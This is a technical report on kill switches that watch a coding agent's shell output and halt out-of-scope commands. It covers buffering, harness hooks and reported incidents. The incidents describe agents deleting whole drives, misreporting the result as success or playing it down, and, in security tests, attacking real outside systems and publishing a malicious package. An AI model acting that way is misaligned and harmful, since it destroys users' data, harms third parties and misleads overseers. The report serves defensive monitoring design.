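# Output-monitored kill switches for AI agents: halting a command when its output shows an out-of-scope target

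## What an output-monitored kill switch is

An output-monitored kill switch is a program that reads a command's output as it runs and stops the command if the output shows it acting on files or machines outside the task. It is used with AI agents, which are language models that work on a task by calling tools in a loop and reading the results. A coding agent can run hundreds of shell commands for a single request. Occasionally one acts on the wrong target, and its error messages or progress lines can name that target well before the command finishes.

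The idea comes much more from people who lost data than from research papers. In *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, a forum post about a misdirected delete in May 2026, a user of the coding tool Cursor asked that agents "automatically halt if output indicates unexpected system-level deletion activity". Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this exact design.

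An output-monitored kill switch is a narrow form of what Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* calls "real-time failure detection", which covers automated systems that track an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flag anomalies, and either halt execution or refer the matter to a person. The kill switch monitors only the command's printed output and halts the command without waiting for a person. Halting a command partway through is most useful when its actions are irreversible, and the report lists deleting or overwriting data as irreversible.

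### One tool call, from request to result

A model produces only text, so another program, called the harness, has to run its commands. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are examples. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a command, edit a file or use a service. The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model stops requesting tools. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can run any command that the user could run from the terminal.

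Here is an invented and harmless example. An agent has put a trial copy of a small program under `/home/ana/demo/scratch`, laid out like a real installation, and the user asks it to delete one temporary folder there, `usr/bin`. The model writes this command:

`rm -rf "$SCRATCH/usr/bin"`

`rm` deletes files, and the options `-rf` make it take a folder with everything inside and ask no questions. `$SCRATCH` is a variable, a name that the shell replaces with a stored piece of text. An earlier command set it to the right directory. But this harness starts a fresh shell for every tool call, and in the fresh shell the variable is empty. What `rm` receives is therefore `/usr/bin`, the directory where the operating system keeps most of its programs. The agent runs under an ordinary user account, so the system refuses every deletion, and `rm` prints a line for each refusal:

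`rm: cannot remove '/usr/bin/awk': Permission denied`

Hundreds of similar lines follow, and no file is lost.

The scope is the set of files, directories, hosts or accounts that the task permits the agent to act on, here everything under `/home/ana/demo`. The declared target is the one file or directory that a given command was meant to act on, here `/home/ana/demo/scratch/usr/bin`. The command acted outside both. If it had deleted the project's source code in `/home/ana/demo/src` instead, it would have stayed in scope but still missed its declared target, so a monitor that checks only the scope will miss some serious mistakes.

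To make this call, the model writes a small block of structured text that contains the command, and often a working directory and a time limit. The harness checks the call against its permission rules and may ask the user to approve it. It then passes the command to a shell, the program that interprets command lines, which works out what the words refer to and starts `rm`. The harness collects the text that comes back on two channels, standard output for results and standard error for problems, and then gives it to the model.

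The model usually receives a command's output only after the command has finished. OpenAI's *Local shell*, a guide for programmers who build their own harness, describes the same loop, in which the model sends a command and the programmer's code runs it and returns the output. In the guide's sample code, the harness records each chunk of text as it arrives but finishes the call only once the process has closed. The harness therefore has the first line about `/usr/bin` almost at once, while the model gets it after `rm` has worked through the whole directory. The model cannot react in between because it computes nothing until the harness queries it again. Some harnesses can also run a command in the background and send its output to the model line by line, but this is less common.

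### Why the output holds evidence that the command text lacks

Anyone who knew what `SCRATCH` was supposed to contain would have approved the command in the example. The problem arises when the shell turns the text into an action. Under the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, the shell splits the text into words and operators, parses these into commands, expands the words, redirects input and output if the command specifies it, and only then executes a program with the resulting arguments (The Open Group, 2024). GNU's *Shell Expansions* gives the order of the expansion step in Bash, a widely used shell. Bash expands braces and variables early, along with command substitutions, in which it runs one command and inserts its output into another. It then splits the results into words and matches filenames, and it always removes quotation marks last.

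Even a simple command may not name the files it applies to. The sample call in Anthropic's *Bash tool* is `ls *.py`, which lists Python files. The shell determines which files match when it expands the asterisk.

Quotation marks can also cause errors. They tell the shell which spaces and symbols to take literally, but when one shell passes a command to another, each applies its own rules. In the May 2026 incident, broken quoting between two Windows shells turned a folder's path into the root of a drive, and the same thing apparently happened in the case that another Cursor user reported in *Agent wiped D*. Symbolic links add uncertainty even after the shell has processed the command. A symbolic link is a file system entry that points to another location, and the operating system follows it only when a program uses the path.

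A checker could work some of this out in advance by expanding the variables itself, but it would need the same variables and directory contents that will be present when the command runs. For a command substitution, it would also have to run the inner command. A call such as `python cleanup.py` is harder to check because the paths are inside the script or computed as it runs. Running a program without a shell removes part of the problem. Anthropic offers this for the small check programs that users attach to Claude Code, so each argument reaches the program exactly as written, with no variable or wildcard expansion. But agents have a shell tool largely because pipes and wildcards are useful, so few people would want that restriction on everything an agent runs.

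A command produces its output after all these steps, so the path in the line about `/usr/bin/awk` is the one that `rm` received after the shell expanded the empty variable.

An output monitor can miss serious damage. By default, `rm` prints nothing about files it deletes successfully, so under an administrator's account the command in the example would have emptied `/usr/bin` without giving the monitor any output to read. Links can also defeat the monitor, because `rm` reports a path as it received it, and a path that runs through a link may appear to be inside the project when its target is outside.

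### Before the command runs, while it runs, and after it returns

Something other than the model can intervene in a tool call at three moments. Before the command runs, a pre-execution check, which is a rule or a model that judges the call, can refuse it. Refusal prevents all of the damage, but the check has little more than the command text to go on. While the command runs, a supervisor can cut it short. A supervisor is a program separate from the model that watches a run and can stop it, and its output monitor reads tool output while the tool is still running. The supervisor therefore has better evidence than the pre-execution check had, but some of the damage may already be done. After the command returns, the harness or the model can examine the complete output and hold back the next command, but the command that went wrong has already had its full effect.

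Harness makers mostly let users attach their own checks before a command starts or after it ends. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists an event before a tool call, one after it succeeds and one after it fails, but none for text that a command prints while it is running. Cursor likewise has one event before a shell command and one after it. Users who want to act while a command is running will usually have to read its output stream some other way.

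Two other protections also work during the run, but they don't read any text. A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system places on what a process can read, write or reach. A kernel monitor detects file, process and network operations in the operating system's core, whether or not the command prints anything about them. In the example, the command was harmless only because the user account's ordinary permissions restricted it much as a sandbox would. Partnership on AI recommends layers of control before actions, during execution and across steps, reasoning that no single control catches every problem. An output monitor makes most sense as one of these layers.

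### How it differs from a stop button, a spending cap and a loop detector

In general use, an AI kill switch is any mechanism that halts, isolates or disables an agent when it behaves unexpectedly. The trade publication TechTarget uses roughly this definition, which covers manual buttons, pauses that freeze a session, and circuit breakers that trip on a measured quantity such as spending. This report uses the term more narrowly, for a mechanism that ends or freezes execution when the output monitor triggers it. TechTarget also argues that the switch should sit outside the model's reasoning, because an agent that can ignore a stop command will ignore it. That is a strong claim, and the design does not depend on it. The model is idle while the command runs, so a stop that relied on its judgement would come too late even if the model were willing to comply.

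A stop button can halt a command while it is running, but only if someone is watching. Anthropic explains that pressing Escape in Claude Code cancels the running tool call, whereas a correction that the user types and sends waits until the running calls finish. A user who saw the lines about `/usr/bin` and pressed Escape would be doing the output monitor's job by hand. But people give tasks to agents partly so they don't have to watch, and a delete can finish before anyone has read the second line of output.

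Spending caps measure something unrelated to the harm. For agents that programmers build on Claude Code, Anthropic compares spending with the cap after model responses arrive, because each response comes with its cost. No responses arrive while `rm` runs, so a ten-minute delete adds nothing to the bill until it ends. A cap on the number of turns can't stop the delete either, because the whole deletion happens inside one turn. A time limit on a shell command can stop it while it runs, but the limit depends only on how long the command has run, so it would stop a long, legitimate build as readily as a misdirected delete.

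A loop detector looks for repetition across calls. The one in OpenHands, an open-source agent platform, is meant to prevent endless loops and wasted resources. It can halt a run when the same action produces the same result four times, when the same action leads to errors three times, or when two actions and their results alternate for six cycles. A wrong delete is one action with one result, however many lines that result contains, so it doesn't reach any of these thresholds by itself.

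### The four parts of the design

An output-monitored kill switch has to do four things in sequence, and it is no better than the weakest of them.

1. **Read.** The supervisor takes a copy of standard output and standard error as the text arrives. It cannot wait for the finished result that the harness prepares for the model.
2. **Recognise.** It picks out the paths and host names in that text and compares them with the scope and the declared target. `/usr/bin/awk` is plainly outside `/home/ana/demo`. Whether the command is acting on that path or merely mentioning it is a harder question, since a great many ordinary programs print the names of system files that they only read.
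3. **Decide.** It applies a rule for when the evidence is enough. Halting on the first suspicious line keeps the detection delay short, this being the time from the first out-of-scope effect to the moment the command stops. It also produces more false alarms, which are halts of commands that were doing nothing out of scope. Waiting for a second or a tenth line has the opposite effect on both.
4. **Stop.** It ends or freezes the command, together with any other processes that the command has started, and it holds the agent as well. If it kills only `rm`, the harness returns the error text to the model in the usual way, and the model may take "Permission denied" as an obstacle and try the same deletion again with administrator rights.

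## Incidents in which the output showed the wrong target

Between October 2025 and July 2026, users reported at least four incidents in which a coding agent deleted much of a drive or file system while the command printed paths outside the intended target. Three involved Cursor on Windows, and one involved Claude Code on Linux. No independent investigator appears to have examined the machines.

### Three deletions in Cursor

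Cursor users reported three incidents on the company's forum. *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command* describes one on 13 May 2026, *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive* one on 15 June, and *[Windows] Agent Shell* one on 28 July. Each time, the agent's command was meant to delete one folder but started deleting from the root of a drive.

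| | 13 May | 15 June | 28 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | "sync", in a code repository | Move the workspace folder to drive D | Convert Excel files to Markdown |
| Intended target | A project subfolder | The emptied original folder on the desktop | A temporary folder |
| Actual target | Root of drive C | Root of drive C | Root of drive D |
| Reported loss | About 250 GB | About 200 GB | 210,201 deletion records |
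| Duration | Not given | "Minutes" | 40.8 seconds |
| Output | Paths under `\inetpub` | About 95 KB of "access denied" lines | Errors for `\Program Files\cursor`, `\System Volume Information` and other folders |
| Agent's next step | Played the event down and carried on | Noted the mistake and called the move a success | Treated it as a failed cleanup |
| User's request | Path checks before deletes, and a halt triggered by output | Correct quoting, and approval for dangerous deletes | Path checks before deletes, and a halt triggered by output |
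| Cursor's reply | Aware of "this class of issue" | Matches known behaviour | The user's reading of the cause is right |

All three commands had the same shape. The agent used `rmdir /s /q` or its short form `rd`, which removes a folder with everything inside and asks no questions. It wrapped this in a call to a second shell and put a backslash before each inner quotation mark:

`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"<path>\""`

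In the May incident, the first shell was PowerShell, which doesn't use a backslash to escape a quotation mark. The quoted text therefore probably ended just after the first inner backslash, and a lone backslash means the root of the current drive. This would also explain why the paths printed in June and July begin with a backslash and have no drive letter.

The May incident did the most damage to other people's services. The agent was running as administrator on a production web server and issued the delete while trying to fix a file permission problem. The command destroyed websites and deployment folders, damaged private keys and removed enough of Cursor that the program would not reopen. According to the user, the agent read output about deletions in `\inetpub`, where Windows' web server normally keeps its sites, but downplayed the event in its reasoning and continued.

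The user doesn't quote those lines. They were more likely error messages than a list of deleted files, because with these options `rmdir` prints only its failures. The user wanted the agent to "halt immediately if terminal output indicates root-level deletion", and also listed an automatic halt among the things a recursive delete should do. Stopping the agent after the command returned would have met only the first request. Cursor's staff asked for the exact command and the approval settings, but did not confirm the cause in this case.

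The June report has the best record of the output, because the user recovered Cursor's conversation database from a backup. The quoted lines name files belonging to CMake, a programming tool, and each ends with the Chinese for "access denied". At around 100 bytes per line, 95 KB is roughly a thousand lines. The user points out that removing one empty folder would have finished instantly and printed no such list. Almost any long output from this command was therefore a warning. The command also merged standard error into standard output, so a supervisor that read only standard error would have missed all of it.

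The model identified the error only afterwards. In its next reasoning step, it wrote in Chinese that `rmdir` had mistakenly deleted the root of drive C because of a quoting problem, and that the move had succeeded.

The June delete may have run for more than 20 minutes. The user dates the command to 21:56, and Cursor's log records at 22:09 and again at 22:18 that folders Cursor was watching had disappeared. The log may have lagged behind the deletions, though, so the command could have finished sooner. The size of the loss is also a little uncertain. The user writes that free space fell from about 400 GB to about 200 GB, but deleting files raises free space, so the numbers presumably refer to space in use.

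According to the report, Cursor recorded this user's approval for a deletion through its own file tool, but recorded none one step later for the shell command that wiped the drive. The user wanted the same approval required for any recursive delete aimed at a drive root, a home directory or the top of the workspace, and Cursor's staff agreed with that direction. The user did not ask for a halt based on output.

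The July incident is the best measured. Cursor's terminal record gives the command's start and end times to the millisecond, and the deletion count comes from the Windows log of file changes on the drive. The command returned exit code 32, which the agent interpreted as a file in use, and a follow-up check found that the temporary folder still existed. Both results were consistent with a harmless failure, because the agent had started the command from inside the folder it was trying to delete, and Windows does not remove a folder that a running process is using as its working directory. Only the paths in standard error showed that something else had gone wrong.

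A second sign appeared in Cursor's log about 12 seconds into the command, when the file watcher shut down because a folder it was watching had been deleted. The command ran for another 29 seconds.

The user asked Cursor to abort a delete whenever standard error contains paths outside the declared target. In the meantime, the user wrote local hooks, which are programs that Cursor runs at fixed points. They refuse a delete if it targets a drive root, the working directory is inside the target or the quoting looks dangerous, and they prompt for confirmation of any other delete. The hooks include the output rule only as advice. When they block or question a delete, they display a message telling the agent to stop if errors mention folders at the root of the drive. The user could hardly have done more, since no Cursor hook runs during a shell command, but the advice would reach the model too late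 to interrupt a delete.

Several other posts describe the same pattern. In *Agent wiped D*, the user lost about 80 GB. A reply under *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows* links to the June report as an example of the same problem. Cursor's staff recognised the bug in *Cursor wiped out my hard disk*, where the user had version 3.1.17. The July user had version 3.13.25, and the May and July agents ran on different models, so the fault is probably not specific to one release or model.

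### Thousands of refusals in Claude Code

The Claude Code incident is older and less well documented. The developer Mike Wolak reported it on 21 October 2025 as issue 10077 in Claude Code's public bug tracker. Docker, which sells sandboxes for coding agents, recounts it from that report. Claude Code had run `rm -rf` from the root of a Linux system inside Windows. The logs contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for `/bin`, `/boot` and `/etc`, and the command deleted every file that belonged to the user.

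Wolak had not switched off Claude Code's permission prompts. Docker says the permission system failed to detect how the command would expand before the user approved it. Anthropic labelled the issue as a bug and a security matter, but those labels don't confirm Docker's explanation. Docker's account leaves out the original task, the duration and what the agent did next.

The order of the messages could matter a great deal. The common Linux version of `rm` refuses a plain `rm -rf /` by default, so the command may well have been `rm -rf /*`. In that case the shell would have expanded the asterisk into an alphabetical list, with `/bin`, `/boot` and `/etc` ahead of `/home`, where personal files usually are. The output would then have shown many failed deletions before the first personal file was deleted. This is a reconstruction, but it shows how errors from system directories that the agent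 cannot delete might give early warning that files it can delete are at risk.

### Losses with little or nothing to read

When an agent deletes files that its own account is allowed to delete, there may be no refusals at all. Docker describes a case from December 2025 in which a user asked Claude Code to clean up an old repository and it ran this command:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The last item is the user's home directory. The user owned the files in it, so `rm` probably printed few errors, and Docker mentions none. The command text was better evidence than the output because it showed the dangerous target before anything ran.

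Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI described a similar problem in Codex in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. GPT-5.6 tried to point `$HOME` at a temporary directory and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access without a sandbox or automatic review. Again, an ordinary user account has permission to delete most of its own home directory.

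In the Mythic Society incident, the command threw the evidence away. The society, in Bengaluru, India, documents old stone inscriptions. According to The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, the director of its digital conservation project was using Claude Code on 19 July 2026 to clear a web application's cache, on a Linux system inside Windows. The agent wrote a command to find each cache folder and start a second shell that would empty it:

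`sh -c "rm -rf \"$1\"/* 2>/dev/null"`

The second shell was supposed to receive the folder's name as `$1`. But the command was in double quotation marks, so the first shell expanded `$1` itself, and in that shell `$1` was empty. The second shell therefore received `rm -rf ""/*`, which applies to everything under the root directory. The `2>/dev/null` at the end of the command discards error messages.

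The deletion reportedly ran for about four minutes, spread to the Windows drives and destroyed about 15% of the society's archive. Because the refusals were discarded, an output monitor would have had almost no output to check.

The agent apparently noticed the missing files while the command was still running in the background. It tried to kill the process and then to shut down the Linux system, but a safety classifier reportedly blocked both attempts as interference with running work. The user then shut the system down by hand. If this account is right, the agent recognised the mistake but lacked permission to stop the command.

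The account is weak, however. It is a blog post based on the user's own bug report, issue 82165, and it attributes the damage partly to administrator rights that `rm` supposedly gained as it moved through the file system. `rm` cannot gain rights that way, and the command ran as `www-data`, a restricted account for web servers. A simpler explanation for the lost Windows files is that, by default, every Linux account in this kind of setup can write to the Windows drives. That would not explain the loss of the Linux databases, which the article also reports.

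### Hosts outside the exercise

An agent can also act on the wrong machine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. In September, the company added a fourth incident and examined the first three more closely in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

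The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed the systems in scope.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later tested whether the model could have recognised its surroundings by showing each tool output from the run to separate instances of Mythos 5, without the preceding context. Those instances judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly read the evidence that way in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the outputs as part of a simulation 72% of the time and otherwise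 did not address whether the system was real.

An internal research model showed a smaller gap. While testing whether the internet was real, it classified 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real system, whereas a separate instance that saw the same items in isolation classified 66% that way. Language models did much of the grading in these experiments, and Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in single percentages.

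These results favour a supervisor that reads the output without the agent's reasoning. Anthropic tested this more directly with a monitor that reviews runs after they end. With the model's reasoning included, the monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because mentions of a simulation in the reasoning led it to classify the activity as permitted. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

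The researchers also replayed parts of the run with edited text. Hints that the surroundings were real made Mythos 5 more likely to say they were real, but barely changed what it did. When a line in the tool output stated that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it. A reminder to stay within the named systems worked 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, and 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. A supervisor that only adds a warning to the output would therefore rely on an effect that can fade within a few turns.

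Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake when it found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the website was real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because the site was reachable and the name matched. In replays, the model acted against the site 67% of the time when a domain record showed an established business, and 69% of the time without the record. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. An output monitor would have needed an exact list of permitted hosts to catch the mistake, and the exercise had none. Anthropic thinks that clear instructions about scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

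The runs were also much slower than a runaway delete, lasting between about 10 and 34 hours. Mythos 5 reached the internet at around its 30th action and published the package at around its 1,400th. A supervisor could have read each output after the tool call finished and still stopped the run long before the upload. These incidents are good evidence for having something other than the agent read its output, but much weaker evidence for needing to interrupt a command halfway.

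### What the incidents have in common

In most of these cases, the agent had an innocent explanation before it saw the evidence. The May agent was already dealing with a permission problem, so more file errors were not unusual. In *Agent wiped D*, an ordinary deletion had failed because a program was still running, and the agent then switched to the recursive delete. The July agent found its temporary folder still in place and concluded that the cleanup had failed. In the security tests, the explanation came from the prompt, which told the models that they had no internet access. Such explanations would not affect a program that only compares paths or hosts with a list.

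The incidents do not show how often this happens. Cursor's staff mention "a few similar reports" and Sottiaux mentions "a handful", but neither says how many commands agents ran. Large losses are also overrepresented in forum posts, because a user whose agent deletes one unimportant folder may never notice or report it.

The incidents also cannot show what share of wrong deletes an output monitor would catch. The four main cases were included because their output named the wrong target, and a delete that prints nothing leaves much less for a user to find and report. Estimating that share would require a sample of misdirected commands chosen without regard to what they printed. Estimating how many false alarms the monitor would raise would also require a sample of ordinary commands.

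## Reading a command's output while it runs

To interrupt a command, a supervisor needs its own copy of the output. How soon it gets that copy depends on the channel that carries the output and how long the program buffers text before writing it.

### When a line becomes visible

A harness usually collects a command's output through a pipe or a pseudo-terminal. A pipe is a one-way operating system channel that the command writes bytes to and the harness reads them from. A pseudo-terminal also carries text to the harness, but the command detects a terminal and behaves as if a person were watching.

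The choice affects timing because of buffering. Programs that use the standard C library normally collect text in a buffer, an area of their own memory, and write it out in batches to save time. No other program can read the text until then. CS50's *setbuf, setbuffer, setlinebuf, setvbuf*, a copy of a Linux manual page, describes three modes. Unbuffered text goes out as soon as the program writes it, line-buffered text at the end of each line, and block-buffered text once many characters have accumulated. The defaults are:

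| Output goes to | Standard output | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A pseudo-terminal | Line by line | At once |
| A pipe | In blocks | At once |

These defaults help an output monitor when a command is denied permission. `rm` prints "Permission denied" to standard error, so it sends the line about `/usr/bin/awk` immediately, even through a pipe. Merging the two streams with `2>&1` doesn't delay the line, because that changes where the text goes without changing how the program buffers it.

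Reports of success can arrive much later. With the option `-v`, `rm` prints a line such as `removed '/usr/bin/awk'` to standard output for each file it deletes. That line is 23 bytes long, including the newline. When the output goes to a pipe on Linux, it is typically held in a 4,096-byte buffer, so `rm` would delete about 178 files with names of this length before the monitor could read the first line. On a pseudo-terminal, the monitor could read that line after the first deletion.

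A programmer can shorten the wait by making a program write out its buffer early or by switching it to line buffering. Users can often change the default buffering from outside the program with the `stdbuf` utility (man.bsd.lv), but it has no effect on programs that manage their own buffers. Python's `-u` option turns buffering off.

A pseudo-terminal is probably the best general choice because it needs no change to the command. However, it normally mixes standard output and standard error into one stream, which a supervisor can avoid by connecting standard output to the pseudo-terminal and standard error to a pipe. Many programs also add colour codes or progress bars when they detect a terminal, and some start to prompt for input. Even with a pseudo-terminal, GNU's *Buffering Concepts* warns that text without a line ending might not appear immediately.

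### A read loop

The supervisor has to turn a stream of bytes into lines that it can check. This pseudocode shows one way to do it:

```
start the command with one pipe for stdout and one for stderr
recent = a buffer that keeps only the last 64 KB

for stdout and stderr, in parallel:
    text = ""
    until the stream ends:
        bytes = read whatever has arrived
        pass bytes on to the harness
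        add decoded bytes to text, holding back any incomplete character
        while text contains a line ending:
            line = remove the first line from text
            add line to recent
            match(line)
        if text is longer than 16 KB:
            match(text)
            keep only the last 4 KB of text
    match(text)
```

The loop reads both streams in parallel because a pipe has a limited capacity, 64 KB by default on Linux. Once a pipe is full, the command pauses at its next write. If the supervisor read standard output to the end first, a command with many errors could fill the standard error pipe and stall, and both programs would wait forever. A Rust library on docs.rs that starts Codex's server avoids this deadlock by discarding the server's standard error. An output monitor can't do the same with shell commands, because it would lose the most useful lines.

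A single read can end anywhere, so `/usr/bin/awk` might arrive as `/usr/b` and then `in/awk`, and neither half would match reliably. A read can also split a character, since the common encoding UTF-8 uses up to four bytes for each one. Split characters would have mattered in the June Cursor incident, where the error messages were in Chinese.

Progress bars often return to the start of a line without beginning a new one, so the loop should treat a carriage return as a line ending too. The size limits keep a command that prints one endless line from using up memory. When the loop cuts such a line, it keeps the last 4 KB because a path on Linux can be almost that long, and a cut through the middle of the path could hide it. A practical version would also pass along an unfinished line after a short pause. Otherwise it would miss a question such as "remove write-protected regular file?", which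 has no line ending because the program is waiting for an answer.

The `recent` buffer holds the evidence that the supervisor can show the user after a halt. Limiting the buffer's size is common. For example, Microsoft's specification for terminals shared with agents lets both sides trim old text to save memory.

The *exec server* in OpenAI's Codex code is a good model for the interface. It sends output as chunks of raw bytes, each labelled with its stream and numbered so that a reader can detect a missing chunk. It also accepts a separate request to terminate the process.

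### Copying the stream or filtering it

The loop passes every byte on immediately, so the harness receives the same text it would without a supervisor. An inline filter, by contrast, holds text back until the matcher has checked it.

Holding text back doesn't protect any files, because a command prints a line about a deletion only after attempting it. The filter can only affect what the agent does next. After halting the delete in `/usr/bin`, for example, it could replace the "Permission denied" lines with a statement that the command had left the project folder. The model would then have less reason to retry as an administrator.

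Claude Code users can get much the same effect without a filter, because a hook can replace a successful command's result before the model receives it. Anthropic warns that removing error details Claude needs can lead it to continue on a false assumption, so the replacement should still name the path and the reason for the halt.

A filter also adds a point of failure. If it hangs, the command stalls once the pipe fills, whereas a monitor reading a separate copy can fail without disturbing the command. However, the separate copy can lose lines. OpenAI's *app-server-client* records a bug in an optional version of Codex's terminal interface, where Codex dropped events when the interface fell behind and a queue of limited size filled up. The fix protected the agent's messages and final results, but its description still treats pieces of command output as "ephemeral". Losing some output is reasonable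 for a display, but a monitor could lose the one line that names the wrong path.

For halting a command, a copy is enough, provided that the supervisor takes it directly from the command and not from a display feed.

### What the harnesses pass to hooks

Like Claude Code and Cursor, Codex documents no hook that receives output while a command is running. These hooks receive it afterwards:

| Harness | Hooks that receive shell output | What they can stop |
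|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `PostToolUse`, `PostToolUseFailure`, `PostToolBatch` | The agent, before its next model call |
| Cursor | `afterShellExecution`, `postToolUse` | Nothing |
| Codex | `PostToolUse` | Nothing, but it can replace the result |

In Claude Code, the best event for checking finished output for misdirected deletes is `PostToolBatch`. It runs after all the tool calls in a batch have finished, whether or not they succeeded, and it can stop the agent before the next model call. `PostToolUse` runs only after a tool succeeds. Claude Code treats exit code 1 as a failure for every command except a short list that includes `grep` and `diff`, and `rm` returns that code if it fails to delete even one file. A hook attached only to `PostToolUse` would therefore never receive the refusals about `/usr/bin`.

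Claude Code has one automatic halt based on output. It writes a command's output to a working file while the command runs, and kills the command if the output passes 5 GB. This rule depends only on the amount of text, and at 100 bytes per line it would take 50 million lines to trigger. Another hook event, `FileChanged`, fires when a file whose name is on a watch list changes on disk, but it doesn't include command output and can't block anything. Anthropic also lets plugins called mods handle events inside Claude Code's process, and documents mods separately from ordinary hooks.

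Cursor's *Hooks* describes `afterShellExecution` as useful for auditing and metrics. The hook receives the command's full terminal output and duration, but has no field for stopping the agent. A user could work around this with two hooks. The first would check the finished output and create a marker file if it found an out-of-scope path, and the second would refuse all further commands while that file existed. This would prevent further damage from later commands, but the command that went wrong would still run to completion.

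According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, a Codex `PostToolUse` hook that returns `continue: false` replaces the command's result with its own message, and the model continues from there instead of stopping. The May 2026 version of the guide notes that hooks catch only simple shell calls and that coverage of a newer mechanism for streaming shells is incomplete. Vaughan (2026), in *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0*, lists eleven hook events as of August, none of which fires while a command is running. On 26 August, OpenAI added another that fires when someone interrupts a turn, but it can only be used to clean up afterwards.

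Both Claude Code and Codex can run hooks in the background, so a hook that started just before a command could still be running while the command runs. The hook would have the command's text but not its output.

Programs that embed Codex have a better option. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* describes an interface that streams a command's standard output and standard error to the embedding program while the command runs. That program can also ask Codex to cancel the turn, so a supervisor built this way would not need hooks.

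The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting editors to agents, offers something similar. In version 1, the editor can run commands itself, with output in real time according to the documentation, and can kill a command that takes too long. A proposal for version 2, *terminal output*, would instead have the agent run every command and send the output to the editor for display. The editor could presumably still detect a wrong path, but it would depend on the agent to stop the command.

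### Wrapping the shell

Someone who uses one of these products without embedding it will generally have to wrap the shell in a small program that starts the real command, runs the read loop and returns the output as usual. Developers who write their own harness can put the loop in the code that runs commands.

All three products let a hook rewrite a command before it runs, so a hook could turn `npm test` into a wrapper call that runs `npm test`. But putting one command inside another brings back the quoting problem that caused the Cursor deletions. It is safer to save the original command to a file, exactly as the model wrote it, and give the wrapper only the file's name.

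Rewriting the command this way can weaken other protections. Claude Code applies its permission rules to the rewritten command, so a rule that forbids `rm` may no longer match when `rm` appears only inside the file. The wrapper would have to apply those rules itself. Where a harness lets the user choose its shell program, replacing that program avoids this problem, because the permission rules still apply to the original command.

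The rewriting hook can also crash or time out. By default, Cursor and Claude Code generally then let the command run without a monitor. Both have a setting that blocks the command instead, called `failClosed` in Cursor and `onFailure` in Claude Code, which is worth turning on for anyone who relies on a wrapper.

The wrapper must keep reading for as long as the command runs, which can be longer than the tool call. By default, Claude Code waits two minutes for a command to finish. If the command is still running then, Claude Code usually moves it to the background and returns a result to the model. A wrapper that stopped reading at that point would miss the rest of the output from a long delete.

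### Tools that return one result

Many agent tools have no output stream to read. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools such as databases and issue trackers. An agent sends a request to an MCP server and typically gets one result when the work is done. If the request deletes the wrong records, the first output a monitor can check may be a message confirming the deletion.

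Hooks can still examine that result. Cursor has a hook that receives the complete response after the tool has run. Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.150.0 & v0.151.0* describes a Codex extension point, added in August 2026, that can inspect or replace the response before the model receives it. Either could trigger a halt before the next call, but the finished call has already had its effect.

The interface between Codex and its clients also includes a progress notification for MCP tools (OpenAI's *[app-server] fix*). These notifications would help only if the server sent them during the work and identified what it was changing. A monitor can't check a message like "40% complete" against the scope.

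The people who run an MCP server can put a monitor on the server, where the work happens, or design the tool to handle large jobs in small batches. With batches of 100 records, for example, a supervisor could check each result and refuse the next call if it shows a problem, which would limit the damage from one mistake to about 100 records.

### Output that never reaches the monitor

If a command prints only its failures, even a perfect read loop gets no output from a successful delete. The `-f` option makes `rm` even quieter by suppressing errors about files that don't exist. A wrapper could add `-v` to make `rm` report each deletion, preferably with line buffering. This would help with a direct call to `rm`, but a Python script that deletes files itself would still print nothing.

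Commands can also discard or redirect their output. `2>/dev/null` throws error messages away, as it did in the Mythic Society incident, and `> build.log 2>&1` sends everything to a file. The shell sets up these redirections inside the wrapper, so the text never enters the wrapper's pipes. The supervisor can't recover text sent to `/dev/null`, but it can follow an ordinary log file named in the command as that file grows.

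Adding `| tail -20` to a command is a less obvious problem. An agent may do this to shorten a long result, but `tail` can't pick out the last 20 lines until its input ends. If the command also merges its errors into standard output, the monitor gets nothing until the command finishes, and then only 20 lines. Otherwise, the errors bypass `tail` and still arrive immediately.

Truncation mainly affects monitors that read a command's output after it finishes. By default, Claude Code reads back 30,000 characters of output, and it cuts long error text in the middle. The June Cursor delete printed roughly three times as many characters. OpenAI's *app-server* also limits captured output, but a client can switch the limit off. A supervisor can avoid truncation by reading the live stream before the harness shortens it.

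Background processes are harder to follow because a command can start one and exit while it keeps running. If the background process inherited the pipe, its output still arrives and the stream stays open, so the supervisor should keep reading after the command exits. If the background process writes to a log file or passes the work to a system service, the stream can end normally while the damage continues. In a local Claude Code session, background commands started by the main conversation have no time limit and can keep running after the agent's final reply.

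A persistent shell, such as the one in Anthropic's bash tool for developers, stays open across many tool calls. A process left over from an earlier command could print an out-of-scope path while a harmless command is running, and the supervisor might then stop the harmless command. Giving each command its own pipes would let the supervisor trace the line to the process that printed it.

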